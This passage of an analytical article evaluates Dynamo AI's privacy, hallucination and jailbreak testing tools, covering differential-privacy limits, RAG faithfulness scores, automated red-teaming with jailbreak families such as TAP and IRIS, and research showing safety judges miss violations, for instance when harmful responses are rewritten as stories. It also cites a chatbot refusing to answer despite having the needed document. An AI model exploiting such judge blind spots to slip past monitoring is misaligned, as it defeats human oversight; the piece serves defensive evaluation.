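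A reader who had both the epsilon and the AUC could check the training as well as the model. A model trained at an epsilon of 1 should not have an AUC much above 0.73. If it did, either the training software would have a bug or the members and non-members in the test would differ for some other reason, such as their dates.

A model trained with a high epsilon may still leak little in practice. The guarantee has to hold for the most exposed record possible, against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset. The usual calculation also assumes that the attacker sees the noisy result of every training step. Most real attackers see only the finished model's replies, and most records are less exposed. Clipping and noise can also make rare details harder to memorise, even when the formal limit is loose. When Lukas and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on court cases at an epsilon of 8,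 extraction recovered about 3% of the PII, compared with 23% without differential privacy.

Near and Darais report a consensus that an epsilon of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many organisations have used values between 1 and 20, but experiments have shown that the higher values don't always protect people in practice. A company that trains with an epsilon of 8 is therefore relying mostly on its test results rather than on the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy.

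### Whose data the guarantee covers

DynamoEnhance adds noise only during fine-tuning, so the guarantee covers the customer's dataset but not the text the original developer used to train the model. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned with differential privacy could still reproduce text from Harry Potter. The guarantee also does not cover documents that a chatbot looks up while answering a question.

Within the customer's dataset, the guarantee usually protects one record, such as a single email. A person with k records gets a guarantee of roughly k × ε. If ε is 1, someone who wrote five of the emails has an effective ε of 5, for which the table gives no cap at a 1% false positive rate. The same problem affects a contract value that staff quoted in 20 messages.

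A company can instead treat everything from one person as a single unit, but it then needs more noise for the same epsilon. Near and Darais warn that two guarantees with the same epsilon are not directly comparable if their units differ. Zemour doesn't specify DynamoEnhance's unit, and for a dataset of emails or support calls, the choice of unit could matter more than the difference between an epsilon of 1 and 3.

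### The cost in accuracy

More noise means less accurate training. Sha and colleagues measured the effect on two fairly small language models, RoBERTa-Large and OPT-350M, using four classification tasks and 1,024 training records. When they trained all the parameters privately, the accuracies were:

| Model and task | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, average of four tasks | 73.0% | 74.8% | 75.1% |
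| OPT-350M, average of four tasks | 59.9% | 65.0% | 67.3% |
| OPT-350M, positive or negative review | 87.7% | 89.5% | 89.9% |
| OPT-350M, logical relation between sentences | 40.8% | 47.5% | 55.5% |

The figures compare only different privacy settings, so the full loss in performance relative to ordinary training may be larger. The loss clearly depends on the model and the task. Stronger privacy barely affected performance on the easy task of sorting reviews. In the last task, the model had to choose among three relations, so guessing would score about 33%. At an epsilon of 1, the model did only slightly better than that.

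LoRA did not reliably help. At an epsilon of 10, it raised RoBERTa-Large's average to 76.0% but lowered OPT-350M's to 60.0%. The researchers' method, which trains only the layers that tolerate noise best, improved on full training for both models. At an epsilon of 5, it raised OPT-350M's average by 2.4 percentage points.

A company with more data would probably lose less performance. In these experiments, each of the 1,000 training steps used 64 records, so training used each record about 62 times on average. With 100,000 records, the same amount of training would use each one less than once on average, and the software could reach the same epsilon with less noise. Larger models also tend to do better under private training. Bu and colleagues cite an increase from 83% to 86% on a set of language tasks when researchers moved from a model with 123 million parameters to one with 354 million.

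That is encouraging for a product aimed at models above 7 billion parameters, but classification scores from small models don't reliably predict how a large chatbot will answer customers. Anyone using DynamoEnhance would need to train models at several values of epsilon and compare their answers.

### NIST's praise and NIST's guidelines

Zemour quotes NIST as calling differential privacy the "best known method" for protecting privacy against existing and future attacks. His post does not name or link to the source, but the quotation fits NIST's published views. NIST argues in the introduction to its blog series on differential privacy that the method resists attacks using outside information and still gives guarantees when an organisation releases data several times. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Protecting trained models in privacy-preserving federated learning* (2024), a joint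 post by British and American officials, calls it the strongest known way to limit what a trained model reveals about its training data.

The same blog introduction mentions a drawback that Zemour leaves out, which is that robust tools and standards were hard to find outside academic research. NIST's advice on evaluating such guarantees is also more demanding than the quotation suggests. In their draft, published more than four months before Zemour's post, Near and Darais wrote that judging any claim of differential privacy means examining every component behind it, including the epsilon, the unit of privacy, the correctness of the software and access to the raw data.

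The final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), replaced the draft in March 2025. In its announcement, NIST said the guidelines should help organisations think about claims such as a vendor's promise that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone. NIST's praise for the mathematical method supports a particular model only if the vendor or customer can state the epsilon, the delta and the unit, and show that the software works correctly.

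### Deduplication and scrubbing

Dynamo AI also recommends two remedies that carry no formal guarantee. One is deduplication, which removes repeated text before fine-tuning. It should reduce leakage, since PII that appeared more often also leaked more often in the GPT-2 experiments. It also makes a record-level guarantee more useful by reducing the number of records that contain the same person's details. Sun describes removing exact copies, which would miss a letter resent with a new date.

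Scrubbing removes or replaces personally identifiable information (PII). Dynamo AI advises a "non-aggressive" form that preserves relationships and uniqueness in the data. This keeps the text useful for training, but unique combinations of details can identify people. Near and Darais cite the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that sex, zip code and date of birth together identify 87% of Americans. Scrubbing also misses any PII the software doesn't recognise, whereas differential privacy treats everything in a record as potentially identifying.

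## Tests for hallucinations and jailbreaks

DynamoEval's PII extraction test can compare a model's output with a list of known items, such as the names in its training data. Hallucination and jailbreak tests have no such list, so they require a judgment about whether an answer goes beyond its sources, or whether a reply counts as investment advice that a bank has forbidden. DynamoEval usually uses another model, called a judge, to decide, so the score depends on both the judge and the customer's model.

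### Three scores for a retrieval system

Many company chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever searches the company's documents for passages that bear on the question, and a language model, the generator, writes an answer from them. Kim describes three scores for such a system:

- Retrieval relevance measures whether the retrieved documents bear on the question.
- Faithfulness measures whether the answer is consistent with those documents.
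- Response relevance measures whether the answer addresses the question.

Together, the scores can help locate a fault. Suppose a student asks a bank's chatbot about overdraft fees. If the retriever finds the page on student accounts but the chatbot gives a fee that isn't on it, faithfulness is low and the other two scores are high, so the generator is probably at fault. If the retriever instead finds the page on standard accounts and the chatbot accurately repeats the fee listed there, the answer is faithful to its source but wrong for the student. Only retrieval relevance is low, which suggests the retriever is at fault.

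DynamoEval also groups the questions by topic. In Kim's demonstration, the retriever didn't find the correct passage for any question about student scholarships, and faithfulness was 9% for questions about disability eligibility. Kim suggests adding documents or improving the retriever for the first topic, and training the generator further for the second. A retrieval score of 0% could mean that the document is missing or that the retriever failed to find it, so an engineer still has to check the database.

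### The faithfulness formula

The faithfulness score uses entailment, which means that one statement follows from another. A model compares each sentence of the answer with each retrieved sentence and gives the pair a score from 0 to 1. DynamoEval keeps the highest score for each answer sentence and averages them:

Faithfulness = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ e(rⱼ, aᵢ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the sentences of the answer, the rⱼ are the retrieved sentences, and e is the entailment score.

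Kaya (2025), in *Hallucinations Are Custom*, describes a bank chatbot that explains how to dispute a fraud alert and then adds rules that its documents do not contain. An answer of that kind might score as follows, with invented scores:

| Sentence in the answer | Highest entailment score |
|---|---|
| You can dispute the alert online, by mail or by phone. | 0.95 |
| The bank has 30 days to investigate. | 0.90 |
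| If your account is over ten years old, the bank must remove the alert at once. | 0.10 |

The average is 0.65, which suggests a mediocre answer even though two sentences are good and one is invented. The invented sentence would be harder to notice in a longer answer, since nine sentences at 0.95 and one at 0.10 average 0.87. A reviewer should therefore check the lowest sentence score as well as the average.

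The formula can also penalise a correct answer. If one retrieved sentence sets a $35 fee for standard accounts and another classes Premier accounts as standard, then the answer that Premier customers pay $35 is correct, but it may get a low score because neither sentence entails it alone. The formula can reward a wrong answer when the retriever returns both an old and a new version of a rule. An answer that repeats the old rule gets a high score because one retrieved sentence supports it, even though another contradicts it.

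Tables are harder still, because the answer may be a calculation that appears nowhere in the source. Kim's example in *How to (Accurately) Evaluate RAG Systems on Tabular Data* (2024) is the percentage change in Apple's deferred revenue between two years. To check such answers, Dynamo AI prompted a general language model to reason step by step and then judge them correct or incorrect. Even with the same prompts, the quality of the judgments varied significantly between models, and GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model both did worse than GPT-4. The judging model also rejected some correct answers because it miscounted the rows of a long table or included rows that the question had excluded.

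### Summaries and custom failures

DynamoEval has separate tests that check a summary against its source document. In February 2025, Dynamo AI began letting customers define their own kinds of hallucination in plain language. Kaya gives three examples from the fraud-alert case. One chatbot refuses to answer although it has the necessary document. Another contradicts itself, saying first that the bank has 30 days to investigate and then that it has 60. The third cites a "Fraud Prevention Act" that does not exist.

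Separating these failures makes sense because they have different remedies and because an unnecessary refusal annoys a customer, while an invented law could cost them money. Kaya also reports that training judges on data from the relevant field improved hallucination detection by up to 10% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. A judge that works well on general text may therefore work less well on a bank's mortgage documents.

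### The comparison with RAGAS

In April 2024, Kim compared DynamoEval with RAGAS, an open-source tool for evaluating RAG systems. The data came from MultiDoc2Dial, a public collection of conversations based on documents. Kim took the good examples directly from the collection and made bad ones by altering the documents or answers, then tested how well each tool distinguished the two. DynamoEval did better on accuracy and AUC for all three scores, which Kim attributes to better prompts and specialised models.

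AUC is a fairer measure than accuracy because it doesn't depend on a single cut-off. RAGAS produced only scores, so Kim had to choose a cut-off to calculate its accuracy. Kim chose the one that gave RAGAS its best F1, which may not give the best accuracy.

The altered examples are a bigger limitation. A deliberate change to an answer may be easier to detect than a chatbot's real mistakes, which tend to be fluent and close to the source. If Dynamo AI also refined its prompts on similar altered examples, its judge had an advantage it would not have on a customer's data. The result is also more than two years old. A buyer choosing between the tools now would learn more by running current versions of both on a few hundred answers from its own chatbot, labelled by its staff.

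### How much a small test can show

Dynamo AI's documentation advises using at most 100 items in a hallucination test. If 10 of 100 answers fail, the measured failure rate is 10%, but chance affects which questions end up in the test. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

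With p = 0.1, n = 100 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is about 6% to 17%. With 100 failures in 1,000 items, the range is about 8% to 12%.

The width of the range matters most when a company compares two versions of a chatbot. Suppose an engineer changes the retriever and the number of failures falls from 10 in 100 to 5 in 100. The range for the second result is about 2% to 11%, so a drop of this size could easily be chance. Running the same questions through both versions and examining the answers that changed would give better evidence. The calculation of the range assumes that the questions are a random sample of what customers ask and that the judge makes no mistakes, so the real uncertainty is larger.

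### The jailbreak tests

Companies also test whether users can push a chatbot into breaking its rules. According to Dynamo AI's *Scaling Redteaming of AI Guardrails* (2025), doing this by hand takes 4 to 10 weeks for one application and one policy, and a company often has more than ten policies for each application. Dynamo AI's alternative is a policy test that works as follows:

1. The customer chooses a policy, such as a ban on giving investment advice.
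2. DynamoEval generates ten areas in which users might try to get around it.
3. It writes prompts for each area.
4. It transforms the prompts using known families of jailbreak.
5. It sends them to the customer's model, and a judge labels each response as a violation or not.
6. It calculates the attack success rate, which is the number of violations divided by the number of attempts.

The ten areas limit what the test can find. A compliance officer who knows how customers phrase requests for stock tips could compare the list with real conversations and add whatever is missing.

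DynamoEval also has static tests, which use fixed prompts, and adaptive tests, which revise their prompts in response to the model's replies. Dynamo AI writes that it "pioneered" two adaptive methods, TAP and IRIS. But *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, and *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* (Ramesh, Dou and Xu, 2024) introduced IRIS. Neither paper lists Dynamo AI as an affiliation.

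When a customer supplies no dataset, the jailbreak tests use sets of 50 prompts. In its reference for programmers, Dynamo AI describes the default for the static test as a small set "for testing purposes". The file is public, so a model's developer could have trained the model to refuse those exact requests. Dynamo AI lists the same file as the default for the policy test, so a customer should check whether the prompts in its report concern its own policy.

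Even a perfect result on 50 prompts is weak evidence. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all 50 fail is (1 − p)⁵⁰. When p is 5.8%, this chance is 5%, so one test in 20 would still find no successful attempts. With 500 prompts, a p of about 0.6% gives the same 5% chance. Attackers can also try repeatedly. At a success rate of 1%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

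The attack success rate also needs a baseline. If a chatbot gives investment advice in 12% of ordinary conversations and 15% of those under attack, its main problem is its ordinary behavior. The Jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, uses the same evaluators to measure how often a model behaves acceptably with and without attacks, and reports the difference.

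### What happens when the judge changes

Some of the best evidence on judges comes from Dynamo AI's own researchers. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four openly available safety judges on 100 responses that people had already labelled, half harmful and half harmless. The last column of this table applies the error rates they found to an imaginary model that produces harmful output in 5% of attempts:

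| Judge | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 22% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 16% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 16% |

All four would exaggerate the problem, because 95% of the responses are harmless and false alarms on even a modest share of them outnumber the real violations. The effect would be smaller in a test where most responses are plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

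Judges can also miss violations because of how a response is written. When Eiras and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses as stories, human labels stayed the same, but the HarmBench judge went from missing 12% of the 50 harmful responses to missing 36%. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy. The researchers warned that a low attack success rate under some judges "could create a false sense of security". They did not test DynamoEval's judge, but the warning applies to any product that relies on a judge.

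*When Scanners Lie* (2026) suggests that the problem is widespread. Erez, Hofman and colleagues studied Garak, a popular open-source tool for attacking language models. They kept the attacks and responses fixed but replaced Garak's evaluators, which mostly look for keywords and patterns, with a language model. The language model and Garak's evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. Reported attack success rates could shift by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the evaluator.

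The same experiment supports Dynamo AI's decision to use a model as the judge. Garak's evaluators agreed with a separate verifier model 72% of the time, while the language model agreed with it 89% of the time. The verifier agreed with a human on 93% of 200 responses. However, Garak's simpler rules were more accurate than the language model in four of the 22 unstable categories.

Rewording a judge's instructions can change a model's measured safety, even when the judge model stays the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3 but varied by only 2.1 points for GPT-4.1. Copyright was the most sensitive category, probably because people also disagree about when a paraphrase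 infringes. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which wording is best. A company that compares DynamoEval scores from different dates should check that Dynamo AI hasn't changed the judge or its instructions between them.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. It gathered 6,642 human labels and found that four safety judges were right only slightly more than half the time on a balanced sample, where guessing would score 50%. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. However, people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals. The result therefore describes the judges' accuracy on difficult cases, not on all the responses a test produces.

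Those difficult cases still determine the attack success rate, because they are the ones a test counts as successes. The researchers suggest multiplying the reported rate by the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. If DynamoEval reports 20 successes in 100 attempts and a reviewer confirms 12, the corrected rate is 12%. The correction removes false alarms but does not add violations the judge missed.

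Company policies may be harder for LLM judges to apply than general safety rules. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they were unlikely to change their evaluations when given a definition of safety that differed from the one they had learned. If a bank bans investment advice, for example, a judge may still pass a reply that recommends an index fund because the advice is harmless by ordinary standards. Before relying on a policy test, the bank could have its compliance staff label some borderline replies and see how often the judge agrees.

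### NIST's proof about fixed guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), he adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement.

The argument begins with the set of prompts that a policy forbids. This set is infinite if prompts can be any length, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces another one. Vassilev then considers the statement that every program that outputs a certain forbidden prompt is longer than n bits. This is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer. Suppose a checker could prove every true statement of this kind. A short program could then search through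 prompts and proofs until it found a proof of the statement for some prompt, and print that prompt. The program needs only about log₂ n bits plus a constant, which is far less than n when n is large. This contradicts the proven statement that every program that outputs the prompt is longer than n bits.

The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt breaks the policy, and Vassilev does not explain the further step from that statement to a successful jailbreak. He also gives a version for real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length, and adds that there are too many possible prompts to test them all. For that reason alone, a good jailbreak score cannot be treated as a guarantee, whether or not the step from Gödel to jailbreaks holds.

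The theorem does not estimate how many prompts would get through or how hard they would be to find. Vassilev thinks defenders can make attacks too expensive for most people, and he recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating guardrails, and planning how to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice favours a product that a company can run repeatedly. It also means that a jailbreak report is out of date once the model or its guardrails change.

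### Testing with and without DynamoGuard

Dynamo AI's policy compliance test measures how well a chatbot follows a policy before and after the customer adds DynamoGuard, the company's filter. DynamoEval generates acceptable and unacceptable examples from the policy's description. By default it also creates variants with different wording, spelling or capitalisation, which is useful because real customers make typing errors. Dynamo AI says this cuts test data preparation from weeks to hours and gives companies a "quantifiable way to demonstrate risk reduction".

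The comparison is reasonable because only the filter changes between the two measurements. But Dynamo AI sells the filter and also supplies the system that writes the test examples. If it developed the filter on similar generated text, the filter will probably do better on the test than on real messages. A bank could check this by having its staff collect and label a few hundred customer messages, then running the same comparison on them.

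The acceptable examples matter as much as the unacceptable ones, because a filter that blocked everything would stop every violation. Suppose 1% of 10,000 daily messages break a policy, and a filter blocks 90% of those but also 5% of legitimate messages. It would block 90 violations and 495 legitimate messages. Reporting only the fall in violations would make the filter look better than it is.

### Human review

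Dynamo AI describes its automated tests as a way to speed up human experts' work, and it encourages customers to review and relabel the results. Human review is a good way to address many of the problems that research has found with automated judges. It is also practical here because the tests are small, and one person can read 50 or 100 responses in a day.

A reviewer who checks only the flagged responses will remove false alarms but never find a missed violation, so the score can only improve. Reading a random sample of the responses that passed as well would correct both kinds of error. Ideally, the reviewer would label the responses before seeing the judge's verdicts, and a second person would label some of them too, since colleagues may disagree about what the policy forbids.
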